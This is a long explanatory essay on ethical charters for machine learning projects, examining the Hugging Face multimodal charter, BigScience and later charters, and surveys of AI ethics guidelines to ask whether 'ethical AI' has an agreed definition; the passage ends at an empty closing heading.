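# Ethical charters for machine learning projects: what they are for, where they fall short, and whether "ethical AI" has an agreed definition

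## What an ethical charter for a machine learning project is

An ethical charter for a machine learning project is a short document in which the people running the project state the values they commit to and the harms they want to avoid. It has no legal force of its own. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn tasks from examples, and a project is a single piece of work with a definite product, such as a dataset, a model or a body of code. Such products are the project's artefacts. The best-known charters became public in May and June 2022. They belong to BigScience, an international research workshop, and to the multimodal learning group at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (A multimodal model works with more than one kind of material, usually images and text.)

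*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ethical charter" more widely, to include the guiding principles that governments, laboratories and international institutions publish for AI in general. These are organisation-wide principles, which the issuing body intends to apply to all its AI work.

The people who write a project charter are mostly those who do the technical work. The multimodal group's researchers and engineers wrote theirs with help from specialists in data governance, privacy and applied ethics, according to Hugging Face's *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle* (2022). BigScience collected participants' opinions, and experts in applied ethics and law then made the final revision, according to its charter. Giada Pistilli, a philosopher at Hugging Face, coordinated the drafting, according to Polytechnique Insights'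 *Giada Pistilli*.

In principle, a group writes its charter at the start. The multimodal group did so in May 2022, a year before it published its first large model. BigScience began in January 2021, but the file history on Hugging Face shows that the public copy of its charter was uploaded on 8 June 2022, a few weeks before the workshop closed. The charter was certainly drafted earlier, since it still refers to the "future Large Language Model". Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) write in *BigScience* that the organisers had already named openness, inclusion and responsibility as driving values when they applied for computing time. The charter therefore put into words a direction the founders had chosen at the outset, but it is only roughly true that the document itself was written at the start.

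A charter is written first for the project's own members. BigScience holds its members to its values individually and collectively, and wants its charter to guide the drafting of its other documents and spread its values among researchers elsewhere. The multimodal group also wrote for outsiders, who it hoped would send criticism early enough for the team to change course. BigScience gives any member who disagrees with a value the right to object. The charter specifies no penalty for a breach and no committee to decide whether one has occurred.

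### The projects, and the stages of a project

BigScience was a workshop of more than a thousand volunteer researchers that ran from May 2021 to July 2022. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes its main product, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that covers 46 natural and 13 programming languages.

Hugging Face's multimodal group released IDEFICS in 2023 as an open reproduction of Flamingo, which DeepMind had kept closed. The model takes images and text and produces text. Hugging Face released a much smaller successor in April 2024 (*Introducing Idefics2*, 2024).

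BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, has since 2022 built models that write program code, including StarCoder. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) sets out the project's values and records how its members made decisions.

Apertus is a family of open language models from Swiss public institutions. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Apertus*, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 2026 release, EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, can also handle images and audio.

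Work of this kind, such as IDEFICS, passes through five stages. The team first gathers data. *OBELICS* (2023), the paper on the model's dataset, describes starting from 41.2 billion web documents and keeping 141 million, with 353 million images. In training, computers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the data well; the larger version of IDEFICS needed about 28 days on 512 graphics processors. The developers then test the model on standard sets of questions and look for faults such as bias. Next they release it, normally with a licence and some documentation. Finally, other people use the model, adapt it and build it into products, mostly out of the developers' sight.

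The order matters to charter writers because a choice at one stage limits the choices at the next. A group that has trained a model on private records cannot easily remove them. Akiki and colleagues note that a project should understand how it will govern data before looking for sources, and should have its sources before preparing and analysing the text. BigScience had a supercomputer booked for a fixed period, so it had to do much of this work in parallel, "with more or less success".

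### How a charter differs from the documents around it

A model usually comes with several documents, and readers easily confuse them. The documents differ most clearly in what happens when someone breaches them.

| Document | Question it answers | What happens to someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical charter | What does this project value, and which harms does it want to avoid? | No set penalty; colleagues and outside readers can object |
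| Organisation-wide principles | What does this organisation value in all its AI work? | An employer may discipline its staff; outsiders seldom have a remedy |
| Code of conduct | How must members of this community behave towards each other? | Organisers can warn or exclude the person |
| Licence | What may other people do with this artefact? | The owner can sue |
| Model card | What is this model for, what are its limits, and how did it do in tests? | Nothing, unless a licence or a law makes the card binding |
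| Technical standard | How should engineers build this so that it is sound and fits with other work? | Reviewers or customers may refuse the product; often nothing |
| Law | What must everyone in this jurisdiction do or not do? | Courts and regulators can impose sanctions |

Pistilli and colleagues distinguish ethics, which concerns how people *ought* to use a technology, from law, which concerns how they *shall* use it, and technical work, which concerns how they *can* use it. In this scheme, a charter belongs to ethics, licences and statutes to law, and model cards and standards to technical work.

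A charter differs most sharply from law. Jernite, Ilić and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, describe ethics as a matter of voluntary adoption, whereas breaking the law brings legal sanctions. Ethics and law can also differ in what they allow. Pistilli and colleagues describe a developer who trains an image model on artists' work without asking. An American court might find this lawful under the doctrine of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, but many artists would still think it wrong. A charter that includes consent among its values sets a stricter standard than the law, but it lacks the law's means of enforcement. Under European data protection law, for example, both a national authority and the person whose data a company has mishandled can take action.

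A licence is closer to the law than a charter is, because it works through copyright or contract. The owner of an artefact permits others to use it on stated terms, and in the behavioural-use licences that BigScience and BigCode adopted, those terms include a list of forbidden uses. The remedy for a breach depends on the country. Pistilli and colleagues report that German and American courts have treated the breach of an open-source licence as copyright infringement, while in France the owner must choose between an infringement claim and a contract claim. Either kind of claim lets the owner seek a court order, which a charter does not.

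Organisation-wide principles are harder to distinguish from a charter because both often use the same words, such as transparency, fairness and responsibility. They differ in scope and in how they can be enforced. A company can apply internal sanctions to an employee who violates its ethical code, and an ethics committee may decide the matter. Volunteers spread over dozens of countries have no common employer to do this. Hugging Face declined to write company-wide principles. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022), staff explained that they offered "no global list of values or principles" and preferred to state values project by project, according to the context and foreseeable effects of each.

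A code of conduct regulates how people behave towards each other. BigScience had one alongside its charter, and Hughes and colleagues record that BigCode requires everyone who joins to follow its code. Insulting a colleague in a discussion channel breaks the code, whereas someone who argues for releasing a dataset full of private addresses may act against the charter while being polite.

Unlike a charter, the model card in Hugging Face's *IDEFICS* is descriptive. It lists the models the developers started from, the share of training data from each source, scores on about a dozen benchmarks, and an estimate of 65.57 tonnes of carbon dioxide for the whole project. It also says that the model cannot generate images. Users break no rule by ignoring this information, though a licence can give a model card some force. BigCode's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes the model on to keep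 the card with it.

Technical standards are the weakest part of the set, at least as they stood in 2023. BigScience wrote its software in Python, which has an agreed style guide called PEP 8, but Pistilli and colleagues note that nobody enforced it. They found hardly any norms for how much computing power or data a model should use, or for how well it should work across cultures.

The word "charter" can refer to rules for a model or rules for people. The Swiss AI Charter, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues print in full, has eleven articles on how a model should behave, including that it should give accurate answers, refuse harmful requests and admit to being an AI. The developers gave the charter to a second language model, which scored candidate answers on controversial topics from 1 to 9 for how well they followed it. The developers then used these scores in training. A breach of this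 charter is a bad answer, which training is meant to make rarer. BigScience's charter is addressed to people, for whom no such procedure exists.

Pistilli and colleagues, who favour charters, class them as soft law, meaning rules without binding legal effect. They concede that a charter alone cannot be enforced in any straightforward way, and think it takes practical effect only when other documents, such as a licence, turn its values into terms.

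### Oaths, principles and guidelines

Ethical charters are older than computing. Pistilli and colleagues trace them to professional oaths, above all the Hippocratic Oath, in which Western physicians commit to standards of practice. They contrast the Italian version, which commits doctors never to perform acts aimed at causing death and so closes off debate about euthanasia or assisted suicide, with the American version, which has no such line. They attribute the difference to Italy's Catholic history. The comparison is a little loose, since American medical schools choose among several oaths, but it still shows that even the most famous charter, in a profession with shared training and purpose, differs between countries on a matter of life and death.

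Modern medical ethics added a second model, principlism, in which practitioners reason about cases from a small set of general principles. In the standard version, these are respect for a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Companies, governments and international bodies borrowed this form for the many AI guidelines they issued in the late 2010s. A prominent example is the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI.

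Pistilli and colleagues argue that authors who aimed at universal validity produced texts too vague to apply. Most of these documents list principles and risks, but very few explain how to act on them. Another danger is what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks the principles that suit what it already planned to do.

Their remedy is to narrow a charter's scope to a single project. They take from the American pragmatist John Dewey the idea that values are "what we care about", formed by people's experience in a particular setting and open to revision there. If that is right, general principles fixed in advance can settle only so much, and people have to work out what matters in each situation. A project's charter can be written for a known artefact, known contributors and a fairly definite set of people whom the artefact will affect. Someone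 who rejects Dewey's theory of value could still accept this argument for specificity. But it doesn't show that a project will choose good values, and a small group can pick principles that suit it just as a large one can.

### Why research groups wanted charters around 2021

The immediate cause was unease about large language models. According to Akiki and colleagues, BigScience started a few months after the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors drew attention to the risks of treating ever larger models as the main way to make progress. Other researchers were asking which values their colleagues had built into datasets and research habits without discussing them. Part of the worry was about data. A laboratory that takes its text from the web for convenience will under-represent people with little web access, and a model trained on that text can reinforce the inequality.

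The other complaint was about control. Private companies trained most of the large models, with no oversight from the wider research community or the people the models might hurt. Le Scao and colleagues say the volunteer collective EleutherAI was the only non-corporate developer of such models outside China before BigScience. They compare design choices in a widely used technology to regulations made without consulting the public, because when developers judge a system by their own measures of performance, their values win out over those of its users. Jernite and colleagues add that regulators in this position always respond after the harm has happened.

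Akiki and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call "train first, ask questions later", the habit of treating ethics as damage control after a model is released. The charter also had a practical purpose. The project was large, and its volunteers came from many countries and disciplines. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the organisers describe the charter as one way to align expectations while leaving room for different perspectives. These explanations come from the organisers themselves, and the fullest appeared after the workshop had ended, so they are better evidence of what the founders hoped for than of what the charter achieved.

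Conferences were moving in the same direction. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, received over 9,400 full papers in 2020. It introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, then in 2020 added a separate ethics review and required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact (NeurIPS, 2021). A new checklist in 2021 extended these demands, and the accompanying ethics guidelines asked authors, among other things, whether their data contained personal information or encoded bias against protected groups (NeurIPS, 2021). From that year the conference could also reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) names four other conferences that had taken steps of their own. NAACL, a regional conference, went further than most. Its *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* required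 authors to follow a professional code of ethics, and a paper without a completed checklist could not appear.

One project charter, written by the multimodal group in 2022, opens with a quotation from the NeurIPS conference guidelines on the harms that machine learning can cause. Conference rules have force because researchers need to publish, but authors fill in the checklists after the data are in place and the model exists. The multimodal group wrote down its principles while it could still change the data and the model.

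## What a charter says: the Hugging Face multimodal text of 2022

The multimodal group at Hugging Face published its charter on 19 May 2022. The charter is roughly 800 words long and has five parts: a purpose, a statement of limitations, a content policy (the list of uses and outputs the group wants to prevent), a list of values, and a closing note on conflicts between those values. Because the charter has no legal force, its practical use is to give people something to cite when they make requests.

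### Purpose and limitations

The group wants ethical principles to be part of the research from the beginning, and it wants criticism early enough to act on it. To get that criticism, it promises to be open about its decisions, about who works on which part of the system, and about how to contact the team. An outsider who is worried about a source of images can therefore ask who handles the data and expect an answer, although the body of the charter contains no names or address, so the outsider has to find these elsewhere. The group also wants to base discussions about technical choices on its goals and values, so an engineer who questions a dataset in a planning meeting does not first have to argue that ethics belongs on the agenda.

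In its statement of limitations, the group calls the charter a work in progress that reflects its thinking in May 2022. It says the document is not a "source of truth" about best practice and that "ethical AI" has no agreed or official definition. A critic therefore can't fairly fault other projects for not meeting the charter's standards. The group expects to revise the text and publish its reasons, so a colleague can propose an amendment without accusing anyone of a mistake.

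In this part, the group also commits to documenting, throughout the project, how it puts its values into practice and what advantages and limitations it finds. This is the easiest commitment to check, because a reader can look for that record a year later. Much of the rest of the charter describes attitudes, which nobody outside the team can inspect.

### Five uses to prevent

The group drew up its content policy by studying existing multimodal systems and considering how people might misuse a similar one. It wants to prevent:

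- the promotion of harmful content and activities, such as violence, harassment, hate and discrimination, including prejudice based on caste, education or social class as well as race and gender;
- violations of laws, privacy, copyright, human rights and cultural rights, and of "any other form of binding documents";
- the generation of personally identifiable information, meaning details that reveal who someone is;
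- the generation of false information without accountability, or in order to hurt or provoke people;
- incautious use in fields where errors can badly damage lives, such as medicine, law, finance and immigration.

The entry on personal information is the easiest to test, because it concerns the model's output regardless of what the user intended. A tester can show the model photographs of private individuals and count how often it produces a name or an address. But the entry has no exceptions, so read literally, it would bar the model from naming a head of state in a news photograph, which is an ordinary task for a system that describes images.

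The entry on laws and rights is too broad to apply easily. Laws differ between countries, and the group does not specify which country's law counts. For high-risk fields, the charter gives no test for who counts as cautious. A hospital researcher who checks the model's answers against those of radiologists presumably does, and a company that sells its diagnoses unchecked presumably does not, but many cases fall in between.

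Even so, a team member can use the list to object to a planned feature, and a tester can use it as a starting point when looking for faults. An outsider who finds someone using the model for harassment can use it to show that the developers never wanted this, which may help in a public argument but does not make the user stop. The group says it "ultimately" wants to prevent these uses but does not specify how. BigScience, by contrast, concedes in its charter that its members can hardly predict every use of their work, and refers readers to the licence and the model card.

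Hugging Face, which hosts the model, has some ways to limit access to it. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) describes a button that lets users flag a model or dataset, which opens a discussion on that project's page. If users flag a model as high risk, the company considers making it less visible, asking the owner to restrict access or make it private, or disabling access. However, the flagging system serves the platform's own content guidelines and covers every project on the site, whether or not it has a charter.

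### Five values and a note on conflict

*Transparency* covers the project's intent, data sources, tools and decisions. The group reasons that openness exposes the weak points of its work, so that others can hold it accountable. An outsider can ask, for example, where the training images came from and why the team chose them. Pistilli and colleagues class transparency as an extrinsic value, one that people hold as a means to something else. They imagine an AI system that collects all its users' personal data and is perfectly open about doing so, which does not make the system good.

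*Open and reproducible work* applies to both the process and the results. The group commits to precise descriptions of its data, tools and experimental conditions, which other researchers need to repeat the work. It also wants everyone to have access to its tools and its saved copies of the model, without discrimination, "for use within the intended scope". That condition limits the openness considerably, since it allows the group to withhold the model from someone who has a forbidden use in mind. The charter defines accessibility separately, to mean that people outside machine learning should be able to understand the research. This definition would support a journalist's request for a plain explanation, but not a researcher's request for the files.

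The group defines *fairness* as "the equal treatment of all human beings" and calls for reviews of unfair bias in both the data and the model's outputs. This is the most practical of the five entries, since it gives a team member grounds to ask for two separate checks. The definition is less helpful because it leaves unclear whether the procedure or the results must be equal. A captioning model may process every photograph in the same way and still make more mistakes about people with dark skin. The group's concern about "negative outcomes" for marginalised people suggests that it cares about results. Pistilli and colleagues describe a more exact standard from the original proposal for model cards, under which a fair model performs about equally well for each group of people likely to use it or be affected by it.

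*Self-criticism* commits the group to keep looking for better ways to apply its values, for example in how it selects and filters training data. It also rules out exaggerated claims. A researcher who thinks a press release oversells a test result can cite this entry when objecting.

The *Credit* entry is a single sentence about acknowledging people's work through proper licensing and attribution. Someone whose code or dataset the team used can cite it to ask for acknowledgement. It is less useful to a photographer who objects to the use of her pictures, because it does not cover consent or payment.

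Privacy is not one of the five values, although it appears in the content policy and the closing note. In that note, the group acknowledges that its values can conflict, as when fairness conflicts with open and reproducible work, or respect for privacy with sharing datasets. It proposes weighing risks and benefits case by case. Under this approach, a colleague cannot argue that openness alone requires putting a dataset online, but the team still has no rule for deciding. The Swiss AI Charter of 2025, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote to govern a model's answers, is more specific. It requires the model to avoid established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits, presume against irreversible actions, and choose the least invasive option that achieves the essential aim. A research team could adopt the same rules.

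### The case for writing values down first

The group's own argument, as its statement of purpose makes plain, is that early criticism can still change the result.

Pistilli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from philosophy. They think a project should discuss its values before developing anything, and they criticise policymakers who turn to ethical principles to repair technology that is already causing trouble. They also see drafting as a moral exercise in which collaborators express and negotiate their beliefs. On this view, the discussion is useful even if nobody reads the finished document again.

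Their appeal to Dewey supports part of this. If people form values through experience, as he held, a team has reason to begin the discussion early, but also to doubt whatever it writes before it has any experience of its model. A follower of Dewey would want the team to discuss its values at the start and again whenever it learned something new from the work.

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, control has become slow and costly. This problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma, or the dilemma of control. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies it to AI and argues that it is worse where developers deploy systems continuously in high-stakes sectors,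 because people may not recognise the harm until it is significant.

Removing one kind of image shows how a change becomes harder to make over time. The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset that indexes more than five billion web images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known illegal ones, and also used classifiers and searches for similar images.

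LAION took the dataset offline that month. It released a cleaned version eight months later, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). According to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*, LAION had removed 2,236 links from a set of 5.5 billion image-text pairs, about one in 2.5 million. Anyone who held an older copy could compare it with the new version and delete the same entries.

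Images cannot be deleted this way from a trained model, because training spreads the influence of each image across a huge number of parameters. The Stanford report recommended that image generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated", meaning withdrawn from use, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The surest alternative to deletion is to retrain the model on clean data. For a model like the larger version of IDEFICS, that would take about four more weeks of computing, and copies that others had already downloaded would still exist.

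A charter could have given someone grounds to insist on a thorough search before publication, although LAION would have learned nothing new from it about these images, which are illegal whatever a project's values are. According to PetaPixel, Thiel said when his study came out that a collection this large should have stayed within a research operation, if anyone made it at all, unless it first received far more rigorous attention. LAION (2024) argues that an open dataset lets the wider community inspect and improve it, and thanks Thiel for doing so. Both have a point, since publication made independent checking easier but also gave the links to everyone who trained on the data in the meantime.

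Writing values down early helps with only one side of Collingridge's dilemma, because the team acts while change is easy but also when it knows least. The multimodal group could list the misuses it foresaw from existing systems, but not those nobody had yet seen. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. His main answer was to keep several options open and prefer choices that decision-makers could reverse quickly and cheaply if they turned out to be wrong, rather than to predict better. He called the expense of correcting a mistake its "control cost". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) points out that writers often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies.

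For a model, this advice would mean recording which data went into each version, training a small model before a large one, and letting a few people test the model before releasing it to everyone. The 2022 charter contains no commitment to keep decisions reversible. Adding one would be useful, because a team can make that commitment without knowing what will go wrong.

Genus and Stirling also note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to take part in decisions about it, but did not explain how to identify them or how they would gain influence. The multimodal group's invitation to send feedback has the same weakness. Those most likely to answer are other researchers who read the company's blog, while a person whose photograph is in the training data may never learn that the project exists.

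### Four things the charter lacks

The charter does not name a person responsible for any of its values, and it sets no measurable threshold, sanction or review date. Whether a two-page document should include these depends on what the team could have known in May 2022 and on which other documents could include them instead.

A threshold would have been premature because the group had not yet published a large model. If it had required, for example, that the error rates for captions of women and men differ by no more than two percentage points, it would have had to guess what number was achievable or important. A more sensible promise would have been to set its limits before testing began and publish them with the results, so that the team could not choose a limit that the finished model happened to meet.

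The case for sanctions is mixed. The multimodal group, unlike BigScience's volunteers, had an employer that could penalise a breach. But it is hard to imagine a fair penalty for insufficient self-criticism. The group relied on its members to expose weaknesses in their own work, and they might have done so less readily if they had feared punishment. Sanctions make more sense for specific acts, such as hiding a known fault, and they fit better in an employment contract than in a charter.

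The 2022 charter is weaker because it neither names someone to receive complaints nor sets a date for rereading the text. Each would take one line to add, and neither requires knowing how the model will behave. Pistilli and colleagues warn that moral responsibility for an AI system is hard to locate, because the answer depends on whether one looks at a person's intentions, the consequences, or the system itself. This makes it hard to assign blame, but it doesn't prevent a team from appointing a contact or scheduling a review.

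### Two later charters

ARTIFACT is a network for the use of AI in particle accelerators, coordinated by the French laboratory GANIL and the University of Oxford. It has more than 40 partners in 14 countries, according to Ghribi (2026), in *ARTIFACT meeting*. Its *AI Trustworthiness and Ethics Charter* is even shorter than the multimodal group's and is based on three outside texts: the European Union's AI Act; the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency; and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Only the OECD principles were available in finished form when the multimodal group wrote its charter in 2022, because NIST published its framework in 2023 and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

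The six principles in the ARTIFACT text include privacy, human oversight and robustness. Robustness covers stress-testing models and measuring how uncertain their results are. The text also lists what each model's documentation should contain: the data and how the developers prepared it, the design and training, the limitations and risks, and test results that include calibration (how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). An engineer can work through this list item by item, which isn't possible with an instruction to be transparent.

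The charter also makes responsibility clearer by having an Ethics Group review compliance periodically and publish annual trust reports. It does not explain who sits in this group or what happens if a model fails. The group's membership matters because, as Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge distrusted monitoring by people who could not take an independent view of the technology. ARTIFACT's news page, *Recent Updates*, listed no trust report in early 2026, but the website had only just opened. Unlike the 2022 charter, this one does not list misuses or acknowledge that its principles might conflict.

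The Dutch project Combatting Bias worked on guidelines for datasets in the humanities and social sciences. It ran from September 2024 to September 2025 with €150,000 of public money, according to the Huygens Institute's *Combatting Bias*. It grew out of GLOBALISE, a project on the archives of the Dutch East India Company, which contain offensive descriptions of colonised people.

Combatting Bias' *Ethical Commitments* mostly pair an admission with a promise. The team acknowledges, for instance, that it works in Amsterdam, in a part of the world that gained from colonialism, and that this brings bias into its research. It then commits to amplifying other perspectives and being accountable to the communities its research affects. The multimodal group admits to imperfections in general terms, but does not describe its own position or identify the communities it should answer to. The Dutch team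 also explains its vocabulary. It prefers "minoritised" to "minorities", for example, because the word draws attention to what others have done to people. It also allows for opposing a use of AI altogether, whereas the multimodal group assumes it will build its model.

The team asks people to read these commitments together with a longer policy, *GLOBALISE Ethics Policy* (Luthra and Zijlma, 2025), which supplies much of what the 2022 charter lacks. It has named authors, a date and a version number. It provides for periodic evaluations, and the team must restructure any part of the project that falls short of the principles. There are plans for redress when the project's work harms someone, and an outside ethics committee reviews research involving human participants.

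Luthra and Zijlma also include a form on which staff assess one part of the project against six headings, with two completed examples. In the report on a dataset of historical place names, Ruben Land and Manjusha Kurrupath record that names used by colonial powers were more likely to enter the data, partly because the team lacked the expertise to work without Dutch and English sources. They had since brought in experts from India, Indonesia and Taiwan to review and add to the dataset. They also concede that users still cannot easily tell why the team chose a particular name. The multimodal group promised to keep this sort of record, but Land and Kurrupath signed theirs and show when they last updated it. Neither completed report sets a numerical standard, and Luthra and Zijlma give no deadline for the reports on the rest of the project.

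## Whether "ethical AI" has an agreed or official definition

The multimodal group wrote that "ethical AI" has "no consensus nor official definition". These are two separate claims, since a term can have a widely agreed meaning or an official definition without having the other. Researchers have mostly tested the claim about consensus by collecting published guidelines and counting what they have in common. Testing the claim about an official definition requires reading what official bodies have adopted.

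### Four counts of the same principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) carried out the best-known review of AI ethics guidelines. They went through four web pages that collect links to them, screened up to 200 Google results for each of six search phrases, and followed the references in everything they found. They stopped on 23 April 2019 with 84 documents, most of them less than three years old. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

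One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 labels, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 into eleven principles. No principle appears in all 84 documents, but five appear in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Sustainability appears in only 14 documents, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

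Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, chose fewer documents, based on their influence. He searched general and academic databases for texts from the previous five years and kept those that tried to cover the whole field. He excluded most national documents, other than those of the European Union, the United States and China, and most company policies, other than well-known ones such as Google's and Microsoft's. This left 21 guidelines, or 22 in the version published in a journal in 2020. He counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole text was very short. Privacy, accountability and fairness were the most common issues, each counted in 17 of the 21 guidelines.

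Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also looked for prominent texts for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They coded 36 documents by hand and grouped 47 principles under eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document. The more recent documents tended to cover all eight themes, which suggests that drafters were borrowing from one another.

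*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), by a team based in Brazil, is the largest of the four reviews. It coded 200 documents from 37 countries, about 98% of them soft law, and identified 17 principles. The table below shows the most common principles, with shares from Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI*. The same article lists the least common as labour rights (19.5% of the documents), truthfulness (8.5%), intellectual property (7%) and the rights of children (6%). The multimodal group's charter is therefore unusual in covering both copyright and credit.

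| Share of documents that include the principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Hagendorff (21) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Corrêa and colleagues (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% | 82.5% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 81% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Safety, security or avoiding harm | 71% | 71% | 81% | 78% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 81% | 97% | 67% |
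| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% | 68.5% |

These figures show that people who write AI guidelines use much the same words. But the four reviews agree to a considerable extent because they cover many of the same documents, which makes them weaker evidence than four separate studies would normally be. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) compared the samples and found that Jobin and colleagues' sample included 18 of Hagendorff's 21 documents and 20 of those that Fjeld and colleagues used.

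The counts also depend on how broad each heading is, and a reviewer who uses broader headings will find more agreement. Jobin and colleagues put inclusion, diversity, accessibility, redress and the right to challenge a decision under "justice and fairness", so a document that mentions any of these counts towards the total. They treated explainability (being able to say why a system produced a result) as part of transparency. Hagendorff counted the two separately and found transparency in 15 guidelines and explainability in 10. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares several older reviews, which found convergence on as few as three principles (Hagendorff) and as many as ten (a 2018 review of 27 documents by Yi Zeng and colleagues).

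### Where the agreement stops

Jobin and colleagues compared the passages behind each principle and found that the documents differed on what it meant, why it was important, which issues and people it applied to, and how to carry it out. They therefore did not conclude from their counts that the world had agreed on ethical AI.

Documents that call for transparency, the most common principle, differ on what it means, why it matters, where it applies and how to achieve it. Some ask developers to disclose their source code, while others ask them to disclose how they use data, what limitations a system has, or who has invested in it. Most justify transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but others value it for legal reasons, for building trust or for democracy. It can apply to the use of data, to automated decisions, or to whether people know they are dealing with a machine. To achieve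 it, data protection offices and non-profit organisations tend to call for audits, while companies tend to suggest technical solutions.

Responsibility is just as unsettled. The documents rarely define it, and they variously assign it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. One raised the possibility of holding an AI accountable as people hold each other accountable, which others expressly ruled out. The documents also differ on who should benefit from AI. Companies often mention their customers, many other issuers mention humanity or society, and the Montreal Declaration, drawn up at the Université de Montréal, extends the benefit to "all sentient creatures".

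Some of the proposed measures also conflict. Developers who want to reduce bias often need larger and more varied datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. Jobin and colleagues found no agreement on which principle should take priority in such a case, or on who should decide. This matters for the charter's claim because a definition of ethical AI would have to distinguish systems that qualify from those that do not, and a list of headings cannot do this when its items conflict.

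Corrêa and colleagues, with a sample more than twice as large, also found that documents define the same principle differently. In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared lists from UNESCO, the European Union, the United States and China, among others, and concluded that there was no "clear and widely accepted" framework. For example, the Chinese norms of 2021 include keeping AI controllable and strengthening ethical awareness, while the American guidance of 2020, addressed to federal agencies that regulate AI, includes weighing benefits against costs and keeping rules flexible. Both mention fairness. But Yi and colleagues were arguing for a unified framework, so they had some reason to emphasize the differences.

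### What the guidelines leave out

Guidelines that agree on what to include can also leave out the same topics. Hagendorff found that only one of the 21 guidelines he reviewed covered the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and the low-paid work of labelling data. Two covered protection for whistleblowers, and two covered cultural differences in what counts as ethical design. None addressed how far companies fund the academic research that is supposed to scrutinise them. Only the Montreal Declaration covered democratic control of AI systems.

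He suggests that the favourite principles are popular because engineers can act on them. Researchers have mathematical methods for measuring bias and protecting privacy, and companies already sell or give away tools that apply these methods. No comparable tool exists for solidarity. This explanation is plausible, but researchers may instead have built tools for the problems that people already cared about most.

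His other, more speculative explanation draws on the psychologist Carol Gilligan to connect the male majority among authors with an ethics of rules and calculation. Women made up 37.1% of the authors whose names he could find, and 31.3% without three reports from the AI Now Institute, which women led. He notes that those reports focus more on relationships and social context. But three reports from one organisation can't show whether this is due to the authors' sex or their discipline, and most of AI Now's authors were social scientists or critics of the industry.

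Hagendorff also states, too strongly, that none of the guidelines discuss threats to humanity's existence. His sample includes the Asilomar principles of 2017, which call for planning against catastrophic or existential risks, and OpenAI's charter, which is entirely about developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or outperforms people across most tasks) safely. It is fairer to say that few governments or companies treated the subject as part of AI ethics in 2019.

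### Whose guidelines the reviewers read

The United States and the United Kingdom together issued 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. China is missing too. The reviewers did not search in Chinese, and Chinese institutions published the country's best-known early text, the Beijing AI Principles, a month after the search closed. Apart from the Beijing text, Hagendorff's sample consists almost entirely of North American, European and international documents. Fjeld and colleagues included documents from Latin America and the Middle East, but none from sub-Saharan Africa.

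Corrêa and colleagues tried to widen the sample by including documents in Portuguese and Spanish as well as English, French and German. Even so, roughly a third came from North America and nearly a third from western Europe, with only a handful from South America, Africa and Oceania. None of these reviews included searches in Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Swahili. Gornet and colleagues accepted only documents in English, because they wanted to compare vocabulary directly and did not trust unofficial translations. They give the example of a term usually translated as "harmony", which in English takes on moral associations closer to the translator's than the original writer's.

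These gaps make the finding of convergence less certain. The missing documents might share the five principles, which would make the consensus wider than the reviews could show, or they might put family, community or social order first, which would mean the consensus is mainly among wealthy, English-speaking institutions. A reviewer cannot tell which from a sample that leaves them out.

### What later reviews found

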